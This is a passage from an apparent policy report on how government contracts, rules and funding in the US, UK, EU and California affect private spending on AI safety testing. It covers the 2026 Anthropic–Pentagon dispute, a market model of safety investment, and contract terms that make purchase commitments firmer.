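The intellectual property terms affect what a supplier can earn from other customers, which is O in the investment condition. The March draft gave the government ownership of anything a supplier developed specifically for the government under the contract, and the supplier could not use that work for anyone else without permission. Without that permission, a supplier that built a monitoring tool to an agency's specification could not sell it to other customers, so the contract would have to cover the whole cost.

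In the earlier example of a $20 million contract, a testing firm could justify spending up to $1.1 million, $0.3 million of it because of expected sales to other customers. If the government owned the tool, the firm could justify spending only $0.8 million.

The final clause protects more of suppliers' own work. They keep products and methods they already had or developed for several customers, along with general improvements that don't contain or reveal government data. The government still owns work created specifically for it. A supplier that wants to sell a safety tool elsewhere is therefore better off developing it at its own risk before signing the contract, or designing it for several customers from the start.

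The March draft also classed every benchmark that the government "developed or used" in its assessments as government data, which the government would own. Taken literally, this would include a test that an agency had licensed from a specialist firm. GSA probably meant only to stop AI suppliers from demanding to see the questions, and a contract with an AI supplier can't transfer another firm's property. But a testing firm would still want its own contract to state who owns its questions.

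### Anthropic and the Pentagon

GSA published its March draft soon after a public break between the government and Anthropic, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes. The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, which was already running on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control.

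#### The demand and the refusal

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and gave it until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to cancel the company's contract, worth up to $200 million, to designate it a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to meet national defence needs.

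Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day, and the Defense Department formally notified the company in early March.

Congress created these designations mainly to protect the government from sabotage and spying through its suppliers. They can exclude a company from defence contracts and stop other contractors from using its products in defence work. Hegseth went further and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law did not give him that power.

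#### The arguments

The department argued that elected governments and military commanders, not a private supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful technology. It said it had no plans to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that laws and policies already limited both. In its view, it could not let a military operation depend on how a company interprets its own terms. It also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter the model at a critical moment.

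Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. It also thought that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered information about a person into a detailed picture of their life. The company said that its two restrictions had not interfered with any military mission, and that the government was punishing it for disagreeing in public.

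The two sides also disagreed about what kind of power a supplier has. A missile maker can't stop the military from using a missile it has delivered, but an AI developer may continue to run, update or restrict its model after the sale. The government can therefore reasonably seek firm terms on continued access, but this doesn't explain why cancelling the contract and buying from another company wouldn't have been enough.

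#### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its speech.

On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation the department had made under a different law. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer financial harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its purchases during an active conflict. They agreed to speed up the case and hear arguments in May.

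The two interim rulings left Anthropic excluded from defence contracts but able to keep working with civilian agencies while the cases continued. As of that spring, no court had made a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully.

#### What the dispute means for safety spending

A company's restrictions on how its AI is used are separate from how well it tests that AI. Anthropic could have agreed to every lawful use and still tested Claude thoroughly, and a company with strict terms might still test very little. Writing a restriction into a contract costs almost nothing, while a good test takes skilled people and computing power. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about whether the government rewards spending on tests.

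The dispute shows that q, the chance that the government still buys, can fall for reasons unrelated to whether the product works. The designation also threatened Anthropic's sales to other defence contractors. As with Moderna, the government could reduce both a company's income from government contracts and its other income.

The dispute could also give developers less reason to look for unfavourable test results, since acting on one could lose them a customer. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it judged its models unreliable, and tests can provide evidence for such a judgement. On the other hand, a military that wants to use a model for every lawful purpose has more need to know where the model fails, and should be willing to pay to find out.

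OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It said the agreement allowed all lawful uses but contained protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other developers may conclude that the wording of a limit matters as much as the limit itself. There is no evidence that any of them changed its spending on tests because of the dispute.

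### Voluntary testing and early access

Some government testing involves no purchase of AI. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave CAISI access to major new models before and after their release. CAISI runs the tests with public money. The developers contribute staff time and receive the findings free of charge.

This arrangement could crowd out private spending if developers left the government to do tests they would otherwise have paid for. That seems less likely for tests that use classified weapons information, because developers can't easily run those themselves. CAISI's small budget also limits how much private work it could replace.

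Agreements of this kind with developers don't make CAISI anyone's customer. It could buy tests from specialist firms to use on the models, but the agreements don't require it to. It worked with Scale AI on DualChem, though that doesn't necessarily mean it paid the company.

#### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the president ordered a broader scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring these capabilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

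Developers in the scheme can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They also help choose those partners, which will use the model to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly rules out any requirement for a licence or approval before release.

The government produces the evidence, and the order offers developers no payment for access. A developer may learn about dangerous capabilities it couldn't have measured alone and gain customers among the partners. The order also directs officials to help agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could lead to sales, but the order doesn't commit anyone to buy.

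One provision that might produce money for tools required OMB to find out within 30 days whether existing grant programmes had funds for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". Any such grants would be push funding, and the natural applicants are firms that use AI to find flaws in software, like the teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. A firm that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour might not qualify.

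#### The defence authorisation act

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to set up a team to oversee the assessment of its AI models. The team is to produce a common framework by mid-2027, with standards for performance, testing and documentation.

The act also directed the department to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers and add them to its purchasing rules. The requirements are meant to protect models and data from theft and tampering, and the department may build them into existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Assessors that prepared early for that certification waited years for customers, so they may be slower to invest this time.

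The framework is more promising for firms that make AI tests, because the department will have to assess many systems and could buy outside help. The department could also use its own staff or accept the developers' results, so it is unclear how much of the work will go to contractors.

### Britain, the European Union and California

The UK government has concentrated on the firms that sell AI assurance. In its 2025 roadmap, it considered certifying assurance products and accrediting the firms that supply them, but decided to start with the people who do the work. A group of professional bodies and other organisations would draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for them, which could later lead to professional certification.

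A certificate of this kind might help a customer recognise a competent assessor, which would reduce the adverse selection described earlier, but it would not make anyone hire an assessor. The roadmap created no general duty for AI suppliers to obtain independent assurance before selling to the government, and existing guidance only offers departments optional questions about a bidder's use of AI.

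The roadmap's AI Assurance Innovation Fund pays for new tools. The government planned to open it for applications in spring 2026. The money goes to assurance firms and researchers instead of AI developers, and it reduces how much of their own capital the recipients need. A firm that uses a grant to build a tool must still find a buyer. The UK AI Security Institute, which already buys outside help, is one possible customer.

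#### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is a more definite customer. Its €9.08 million tender has six lots, including the one FAR.AI's consortium won and others on subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. If all six run for three years, as FAR.AI's does, the office is spending about €3 million a year.

The AI Act also gives the office legal powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand access to a model, test it and appoint independent experts to help. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

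This combination could help specialists get access to the models they need to test, which is one of their main problems. A developer can turn away a specialist, but can't as easily refuse a regulator that has hired one. Because the Commission pays them, specialists also have less need to please the developer.

SecureBio had built tests before the first tender. Other firms may now do the same in the hope of a second, but the Commission hasn't guaranteed one.

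European requirements can also affect sales in the United States. The final GSA clause requires suppliers to disclose whether they have modified their models to meet a foreign government's requirements. A developer that added a safeguard because of the AI Act might have to report it to an American contracting officer. The disclosure carries no automatic penalty, but a supplier may worry about how officials will interpret it.

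#### California

California requires companies that bid for state contracts to disclose whether their products include generative AI and to complete a fact sheet about it. The department making the purchase then assesses the risks, and consults the state's Department of Technology on riskier projects. The state pays for this review, so the supplier pays only for its own paperwork. A supplier that doesn't comply can lose the sale, but neither the paperwork nor the review requires a new test by an independent assessor.

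In March 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to propose new certifications for AI suppliers. Companies would attest to their policies against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, and explain how they enforce those policies. The order also lets California make its own judgment about a company that the federal government has called a supply-chain risk. The state could therefore keep buying from a supplier in Anthropic's position even if federal agencies did not.

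Requiring an attestation can lead a careful company to check its claim, because it could lose the contract if the claim is false, but a less careful company can sign without checking. Whether the new certifications lead to more testing will depend on whether the state verifies them and how it decides whether a policy is working.

### Customers and rights to test

The table compares the measures from the point of view of a company deciding whether to invest in testing.

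| Measure | Who produces the evidence | Who pays | What the supplier gains or risks | Does it create a paying customer for testing tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance, 2025 | Agencies, with documents from suppliers | Each side pays for its own work | The agency can buy a system, or must stop using one | Possibly, if an agency buys outside help |
| GSA clause | Suppliers provide documents; the government can run tests | Each side pays for its own work | Government sales, or suspension and removal costs | No, only a right to test |
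| CAISI agreements | CAISI | The government; developers provide access | Free findings and goodwill | No, though CAISI could buy tests separately |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government security agencies | The government; developers provide access | Early findings and a say in who gets access | No, apart from possible grants |
| Defence act, fiscal year 2026 | Mainly the Defense Department | The government for assessments; suppliers for security | Defence sales, if they meet the standards | Possibly, once the framework exists |
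| UK assurance fund | Assurance firms | The government, through grants | Money for development | No, it funds the making of tools |
| EU AI Office tender | Specialist groups | The European Commission | Contract income | Yes |
| California's purchasing rules | Suppliers, with a state review | Each side pays for its own work | State sales | No |

Of these measures, only the EU tender clearly creates a customer for AI evaluation work, although the UK AI Security Institute's separate research contracts also do. The American rules mostly give the government a right to examine or test what it buys. The risk of losing a sale, as in the example of the $4 million order, can still prompt private spending on evaluations, but AI developers will probably spend most of that money in-house.

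Agencies could fairly easily turn a right to test into demand for specialists' work. If GSA bought a licence for a set of safety tests and ran them on every model it sells to other agencies, the test maker would have a customer and the agencies could share the cost. The existing clause would give GSA the access it needed, but there is no budget for the tests and no commitment to keep buying them.

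#### Has private spending changed?

No published figures seem to link any of these measures to a company's own spending on safety tests. GSA received more than 75 comments on its proposals in the summer of 2026, and several of its later changes matched what commenters had requested. The comments show that the companies and groups that responded cared about the terms, but they do not show that companies paid for tests because of them.

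The GSA clause took effect only in October 2026, so it is too early to expect much evidence on it. The older measures are difficult to study because developers were already expanding their tests while these rules changed. They did so partly because their models were becoming more dangerous and partly because of European law and public pressure, so testing could have risen after 2024 without any purchasing rule.

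Researchers could learn more by comparing similar companies that depend on government sales to different degrees. They could check whether companies that sell through GSA began testing in the areas its clause covers while other companies did not. For specialist firms, they could ask how many government customers paid for tests, how much the firms spent before winning those sales, and whether investors mentioned government demand when they funded the firms.

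Such a study would also have to separate spending on tests from spending on compliance. A supplier may hire lawyers to review its contracts, staff to track model changes and engineers to build an interface for the government's benchmarks. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes substantial continuing duties on data protection, incident reporting and supervision of subcontractors. All of this work costs the company its own money, and some of it protects the government, but none of it necessarily produces a better test of whether a model is dangerous.

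## How much weight government money carries with AI developers

A purchasing rule or a research contract can change what a developer spends only if the developer wants the government's business. OpenAI and Anthropic earn little from known government contracts and could easily do without the money. But they have spent money to win government users, and Anthropic told a court that a ban could cost it billions of dollars.

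### Contract ceilings and money paid

In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes of AI tools for the military. Each agreement allowed the department to pay up to $200 million. The total would reach $800 million only if the department exercised all its options, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

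The government had legally committed much less. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, lists $2.0 million for OpenAI, or 1% of the ceiling, in a record last updated in March 2026. Its record for Anthropic shows the same amount but dates from August 2025. The database may also miss later orders. Contract papers described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that the department added work to the agreements over time, but the department blacked out the details in those papers.

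Civilian agencies paid even less at first. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. GSA is now replacing such offers as they expire. OpenAI's new agreement, which GSA expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, gives agencies a 50% discount on usage for 27 months. It has no minimum order, so it doesn't guarantee OpenAI any sales.

GSA puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion and says they gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, which works out to $400 in savings per employee. Agencies would presumably have bought much less at full price, so the developers gave up less than $1.4 billion. They did spend some of their own money to win government users, but it went toward discounted access, which doesn't produce safety tests.

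### Shares of revenue

The latest revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from unnamed sources. Axios reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised figures scale up recent sales to a full year, so they can be well above what a fast-growing company has earned over the past 12 months.

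The table spreads each government amount evenly over the period it covers.

| Government money | Amount per year | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, money committed | $1 million | OpenAI's revenue, $70 billion | 0.001% |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, ceiling | $100 million | OpenAI's revenue, $70 billion | 0.14% |
| Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, ceiling | $100 million | Anthropic's revenue, $65 billion | 0.15% |
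| All federal AI contracts, money committed | $2.9 billion | Both companies' revenue, $135 billion | 2.1% |

The last row shows what the share would be if the two companies had won every federal AI contract. It uses figures from Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026). *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* counts 1,743 contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI, with $7.2 billion committed and a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for almost 99% of the potential value, so a civilian agency would have very little to offer developers it wanted to influence.

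A contract of a fixed size also matters less to a developer as its revenue grows. When OpenAI won its award in June 2025, its annualised revenue was $10 billion, and $100 million a year would have been 1% of that.

A contract can still be valuable to a developer when it makes up a small share of revenue. At a 15% margin, a contract that paid the full $200 million would earn $30 million in profit, enough to justify a lot of testing if the government required it. The $2 million actually committed would earn $300,000.

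### The same sums for specialists

The UK government's figures for its AI assurance market imply that companies averaged about £1.9 million in gross value added (roughly sales minus purchases from other businesses) in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's £5 million research contract is more than two and a half times that average. The average includes firms that do many kinds of assurance, so it's only a rough guide to firms that test the most capable models.

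Some contracts are small even for specialist organizations. An equal share of the FAR.AI consortium's EU contract might pay for one researcher. It's hard to say how much METR, Apollo Research and Transluce depend on government money, because they don't seem to have published the share of their income that comes from it.

If CAISI spent half its $10 million annual budget on outside tests, that $5 million could probably support several small groups. OpenAI takes in the same amount about every 40 minutes at its reported revenue rate.

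### Influence beyond the money

#### Access to classified work

The military can offer developers things that private customers can't. According to The Intercept, the 2025 agreements let the companies receive briefings on military operations and threats, as well as datasets for testing AI in military uses. The companies also agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy.

In February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, other companies moved quickly to take its place. By May the Pentagon had agreements with seven of them, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026). Their eagerness suggests that they value classified work, but they may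 simply expect it to become profitable. There is no evidence that the prospect of access led any of them to spend more on safety tests.

The 2025 agreements did include some safety work. All four companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that developers' forecasts had so far included little evidence and that reporting on their own products was a conflict of interest. The government is buying these exercises directly, so they aren't evidence of private investment. The shared datasets could also make the military's tests less reliable if developers trained on them.

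#### Reputation with other buyers

A government contract might reassure a bank or a hospital that a model is safe. The gold medal at the Royal Agricultural Society's shows seems to have worked as advertising in this way, but there is no comparable evidence for AI.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can do well without the government's approval. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was on track for at least $18 billion in 2026 revenue. Five months into its dispute with the government, its annualised revenue was reportedly above $65 billion. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and a court had blocked some of the government's measures. Some customers may also have liked the company's stand.

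#### Fear of exclusion

There is better evidence that developers fear being shut out. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a federal court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk. He estimated that the government's actions could reduce total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Most of the loss he feared would therefore have come from other customers. Rao was trying to persuade a judge that the harm was serious, so his estimate may be high.

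Some of Anthropic's customers were worried too. Figma, a design software company, uses Claude in products it sells to federal agencies. It warned investors that it might lose government sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). The warning doesn't show that Figma lost anything, because companies list many risks that never happen.

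The $60 billion in Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) is the total that investors had put into Anthropic. It is the most they could lose of that money, and nobody was predicting that they would lose all of it.

A threat of exclusion pushes a developer towards whatever the government wants. In Anthropic's case, the government wanted fewer limits on use, and testing was not the issue. Anthropic refused despite the threat, and a federal judge overturned the supply-chain designation in August 2026, according to The Intercept. A government could threaten to exclude developers that don't test their models properly, but the threat would be credible only if the government had another supplier.

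### A model of private demand for safety

Private customers provide nearly all of a developer's revenue, so they could influence its safety spending more than the government does. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how they might do so.

In the model, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, the agency pays the fine or suffers the damage to its reputation, and the developer loses nothing directly. The developer still has a reason to make its AI safer, because a safer AI saves the agencies money and the developer can charge them part of what they save.

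The developer first chooses how much safety training to pay for. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and each agency decides whether to add more training of its own. Finally, the agencies compete for customers.

#### What each side spends

Let N be the total amount of effective safety training in an agency's chatbot. Tsoy assumes that more training reduces the cost of accidents, but by less and less. An agency should keep adding training until one more unit costs as much as it saves, which happens at

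N = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b measures how costly accidents are, A measures how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise, β measures how quickly training reduces accidents, and λ is the price of a unit of training.

Suppose accidents cost the agency 100/N, where N is the total number of units of training, and each unit costs 1. The total cost, 100/N + N, is lowest when N is 10. If the developer's work already provides 2 units, the agency will add 8.

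The developer's training is less effective because it isn't tailored to any one agency. Suppose that n units of it save each of eight agencies √n units, or 8√n in total. The developer would buy 16 units if it could collect all of that saving, but only 4 if it could collect half. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for the other 12, but they negotiate separately and none wants to pay for training that benefits its rivals.

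Tsoy finds that a developer invests more when it charges a subscription than when it adds its profit to the price of each use, because the subscription lets it keep more of the saving. A $1 subscription wouldn't have this effect, because it leaves the developer with almost none of the saving.

#### Competition

Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because each can win business from the others by having fewer costly accidents. But strong competition also shrinks those profits, which can reduce how much the agencies gain from a safer chatbot. The developer has a stronger incentive to invest when it has more customers, because one improvement benefits all of them.

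#### Audits, fines and subsidies

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to the example.

| Policy | From the developer | Added by each agency | Total safety training, N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| An audit makes the developer buy 16 units | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Each finished chatbot must have at least 15 units | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Fines quadruple the cost of accidents | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| A subsidy pays half the agencies' training costs | 1 | 13.1 | 14.1 |

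In this example, auditing the developer makes safety cheaper for the agencies but doesn't increase total safety, because they cut back on their own training. The total would rise only if the audit required more than 100 units. A minimum standard for the finished chatbot raises the total. It resembles a purchasing rule under which an agency tests a system before using it. The subsidy also increases total safety, but the developer does less safety work because that work saves the agencies less money.

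Strict standards and large fines reduce profits, so companies might stop using AI or the developer might leave the market. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer would change little in Tsoy's model, because the developer would charge higher fees to cover it.

#### What the model assumes

Tsoy's results come from a theoretical model, not data on actual spending. The model assumes that the customers are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest, and that the government enforces its rules perfectly. In an extension of the model, adding developers lowers fees without changing investment.

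Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, because a customer such as a travel agency has no reason to pay for a model that is less useful to someone trying to poison people.

In the model, "safety investment" means extra training, and customers know how much of it a developer has done. In practice, customers would need good tests to find out, and without such tests the developer couldn't charge more for safety. Independent tests might therefore increase private spending on safety even if developers don't pay for the tests.

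### Demand from laws, insurers and businesses

Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements for government purchasing. These are a practical place to start because a government can set terms for what it buys. But they don't apply to developers that don't sell to the government, and a developer that finds the terms too expensive can give up the sale.

A law can avoid this problem because an audit duty, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, can apply to a developer whether or not the state is a customer. The developer has to pay for an audit to stay in business there, which can create more demand for audits than a small government contract would. But a developer that chooses its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

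As introduced in 2025, two California bills took other approaches. Under SB 813, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The value of a certificate would therefore depend on how likely the developer was to lose such a lawsuit. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. This could help customers avoid bad auditors, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone hire an auditor.

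Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. It would matter more if the law required audits than if they were voluntary, since developers that have to buy an audit may not care about its quality.

#### Insurers

Insurers could create demand for safety tests by charging less to developers with good results. If a $1 million test reduced a developer's annual premium from $20 million to $18 million, the developer would gain by paying for it. Some insurers have instead asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests and to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

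An insurer has less reason to care about the worst disasters, because policies normally cap payouts. Once the likely damage exceeds the cap, reducing the damage may save the insurer nothing. There also seems to be no public evidence yet that insurance discounts have led a large developer to buy more safety tests.

#### Business customers

Businesses have much more to spend than governments, but they mostly want to know whether a model works for them. A bank might pay to find out whether a chatbot leaks account details, but it has little reason to test whether the chatbot can help make a nerve agent. Government demand is therefore likely to matter most for tests of dangers to the public.

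### Telling new spending from relabelled spending

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish how much it spends on safety testing. Their system cards describe the tests they ran, but don't show what the tests cost or whether the companies would have run them anyway. The companies also use many of the same tests to improve their products, so they could reasonably report very different amounts for the same work.

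Federal contract records show little about how much private spending government money attracts. HigherGov's entry for OpenAI's Pentagon agreement lists non-government funding as "None Reported", but OpenAI may still have spent its own money on the project. US law can require a company to cover a third of the cost of a prototype project like this one from non-government sources. Projects with significant involvement by "non-traditional" defence contractors are exempt, and the record lists OpenAI's project as one of them.

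Suppose a developer says that its annual spending on safety tests rose from $40 million to $70 million after it won a government contract. An auditor finds that $10 million of the new total pays for a product-quality team that the company has moved into its safety department. On the old definition, spending rose to only $60 million. The government reimbursed $2 million of that, and similar developers without a contract increased their spending by 40% over the same period. If this developer would have done the same, it would have spent $56 million anyway. The additional own spending is

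($60 million − $2 million) − $56 million = $2 million

The developer could truthfully report a $30 million increase, even though the contract had led it to spend only $2 million more of its own money.

To make this calculation, an agency would need to know how much the developer spent on safety tests, under a fixed definition, before the contract was announced. It could also ask for records that are harder to relabel, such as invoices from outside assessors, staff hours and the computing time used for each test. A developer would probably want to keep these figures from competitors, so an independent accountant might have to check them in confidence.

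The comparison with other developers is the weakest part, because there are few of them and they release models at different times. An agency could instead compare tests within one company. If a contract required chemistry tests but not cyber tests, the agency could check whether the company's spending on chemistry tests grew faster than its spending on cyber tests. That would mislead if the company had moved staff from cyber to chemistry, so the agency would also need to look at total spending on tests.

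Specialist firms should be easier to study because they have fewer projects and less scope to move costs between them. For non-profits, the agency should also ask about donations. If a government contract pays for a test that a donor would otherwise have funded, and the donor spends the money on something unrelated to AI, the contract has produced no additional testing.

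## Contract terms that make a promise harder to withdraw

A specialist testing firm can plan around government money only if it trusts that the money will arrive. A contract can help by requiring the government to pay if it withdraws its promise, but US law limits how firmly an official can commit the government.

### What a US agency can promise

The US government can spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and Congress usually sets agencies' budgets one year at a time. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more money than Congress has provided, or to commit money before Congress provides it, unless another law allows this. Officials who knowingly break the act can go to prison.

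An agency that wants AI tests for the next five years normally can't promise unconditionally to pay for all of them. It often signs a one-year contract with options for four more years. The supplier has to deliver if the agency takes up an option, but the agency is free to decline. The agency also can't easily set money aside for the later years, because its right to commit the money usually expires.

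Most federal contracts also let the government terminate "for convenience", even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. A private customer that ended a contract early would often owe the supplier its lost profit, but the government usually doesn't. A supplier can challenge the termination but generally has to show bad faith or something close to it.

### What a supplier gets back

If the government cancels a fixed-price contract, the standard terms require it to pay the agreed price for work it has accepted. For unfinished work, it pays the supplier's reasonable costs, a fair profit on the work done so far, and the cost of closing the project down. It doesn't pay the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work.

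Suppose a firm has a $3 million contract with a 10% profit on costs, and the government terminates it after the firm has spent $1 million. The firm might recover about $1.1 million plus the cost of closing out the contract. If it had instead spent that $1 million on a prototype before winning the contract, it would usually recover none of it through the termination, because costs from before the award count only in narrow cases, such as when the firm had to start early to meet the delivery date.

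The standard terms therefore give the least protection to the spending a government hopes to attract, at least when a firm can't recover it as overhead.

The Pentagon's prototype agreements with AI developers are a partial exception. Most standard purchasing rules don't apply to them, so the two sides can negotiate their own termination terms. But the Pentagon still needs money from Congress to pay what it has agreed to pay.

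### Ways to make the promise firmer

#### Money set aside in advance

Congress can provide the money for a future purchase before anyone has made the product. When it set up Project BioShield in 2004, it put about $5.6 billion into a special reserve fund for purchases over ten years. A company developing a vaccine didn't have to worry that a later Congress would leave the purchase out of the budget.

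The fund's main drawback was that the government couldn't freely use the money for anything else. Congress later grew impatient with this and moved well over $1 billion to other health programmes. After the ten years ended, it went back to funding BioShield mostly year by year. A reserve also protects a supplier only against a lack of funds. It didn't stop HHS from cancelling VaxGen's contract or the FDA from asking for more evidence.

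#### Escrow or an outside guarantor

An independent body can hold the money, or promise to pay if the government doesn't. For the pneumococcal vaccine, the World Bank agreed to provide the money donors had pledged on schedule, even if a donor paid late. A US agency would probably need special permission from Congress to put money in escrow, because federal law generally bars agencies from paying for things before receiving them.

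A foundation could instead guarantee to compensate the supplier if the government cancels. If it promised a testing firm $3 million and the chance of cancellation was 20%, it would expect to pay $600,000 but would have to keep the full $3 million available. Officials may find it easier to cancel, though, when somebody else compensates the supplier.

#### Minimum purchases

A federal contract for an uncertain quantity must include a minimum order, but the minimum can be small. An agency that expects to buy $10 million of tests and guarantees $50,000 has promised very little. If the agency fails to order the minimum, the supplier can claim damages, although courts usually base these on the supplier's lost profit rather than the full price.

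A larger minimum may leave the agency paying for tests it no longer needs, but it is less wasteful for tests of new models than for copies of software, because developers are likely to keep releasing models.

#### Milestone payments

Paying at milestones is probably the easiest method for an agency, because the agency can pay for each year's work from that year's budget. It also lets small non-profits compete without borrowing. However, the government pays for some tools that later fail, and the supplier invests less of its own capital. The government gets more for its money by paying suppliers for passing a blind trial than for submitting a progress report.

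#### Multi-year contracts with cancellation charges

US law allows some contracts to cover up to five years of purchases, while Congress funds them a year at a time. If Congress doesn't fund a later year, the government cancels the remaining years and pays the supplier a charge to cover initial costs the supplier expected to recover gradually.

Suppose a firm spends $5 million at the start of such a contract and includes $1 million of it in each of five annual prices. If the government cancels after two years, the firm still has $3 million to recover, and the cancellation charge can cover up to that amount. This maximum falls each year as the firm recovers more. Civilian agencies normally have to set aside money for the estimated cost of ending the contract early, so this method ties up part of their budget even if they never cancel.

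#### Several winners

An agency can also split the purchase between two suppliers. In the earlier contest for a contract worth $40 million in profit, four firms each spend $2 million to enter.

Suppose the agency instead offers two contracts, each worth W = $20 million in profit, and no firm can win both. If the second winner emerges from the remaining firms by the same rule as the first, each of n firms spends

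x = (W/n) × [2 − 2/n − 1/(n − 1)]

A fifth firm now finds it worthwhile to enter, and each of the five spends $5.4 million on its tool. Total private spending, including entry costs, is $37 million, almost the same as the $38 million in the original contest. But each firm now has a 40% chance of winning instead of 25%, and loses $7.4 million instead of $9.5 million if it doesn't win.

The agency ends up with two tools, so it can carry on if one supplier fails. But each tool has had 28% less spent on it than before, and the agency pays to run both.

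### The 2026 munitions agreements

The US military is asking companies to invest on the promise of future orders, on a far larger scale than anything in AI testing. In 2026 the Defense Department signed framework agreements with missile makers. The companies are to expand their factories in return for years of purchases. Primary Ignition's *Framework Deals Anchor a Patriot and THAAD Production Surge* (2026), an article for investors, reports that Lockheed Martin agreed in January to raise its output of THAAD interceptors from 96 to 400 a year. It also agreed to raise its capacity for the latest Patriot interceptors from about 600 to 2,000 a year.

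Other companies have signed similar agreements, including Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Honeywell and newer companies such as Anduril that make cheaper weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Inks 7-Year Deals With GD, Lockheed on PAC-3, THAAD*. In October, BAE Systems signed one for up to 25,000 guidance kits a year (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, BAE sign deal for up to 25,000 precision-guided munition kits*).

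#### What is binding

The seven-year agreements with Lockheed and General Dynamics, which makes parts for the interceptors, guarantee a minimum quantity each year. But RTTNews' *US Signs Deals To Scale Up THAAD, Patriot Missile Production* (2026) adds that the funding depends on annual appropriations. If Congress doesn't provide the money, the companies would have to rely on whatever cancellation terms they have negotiated, which the department doesn't seem to have published.

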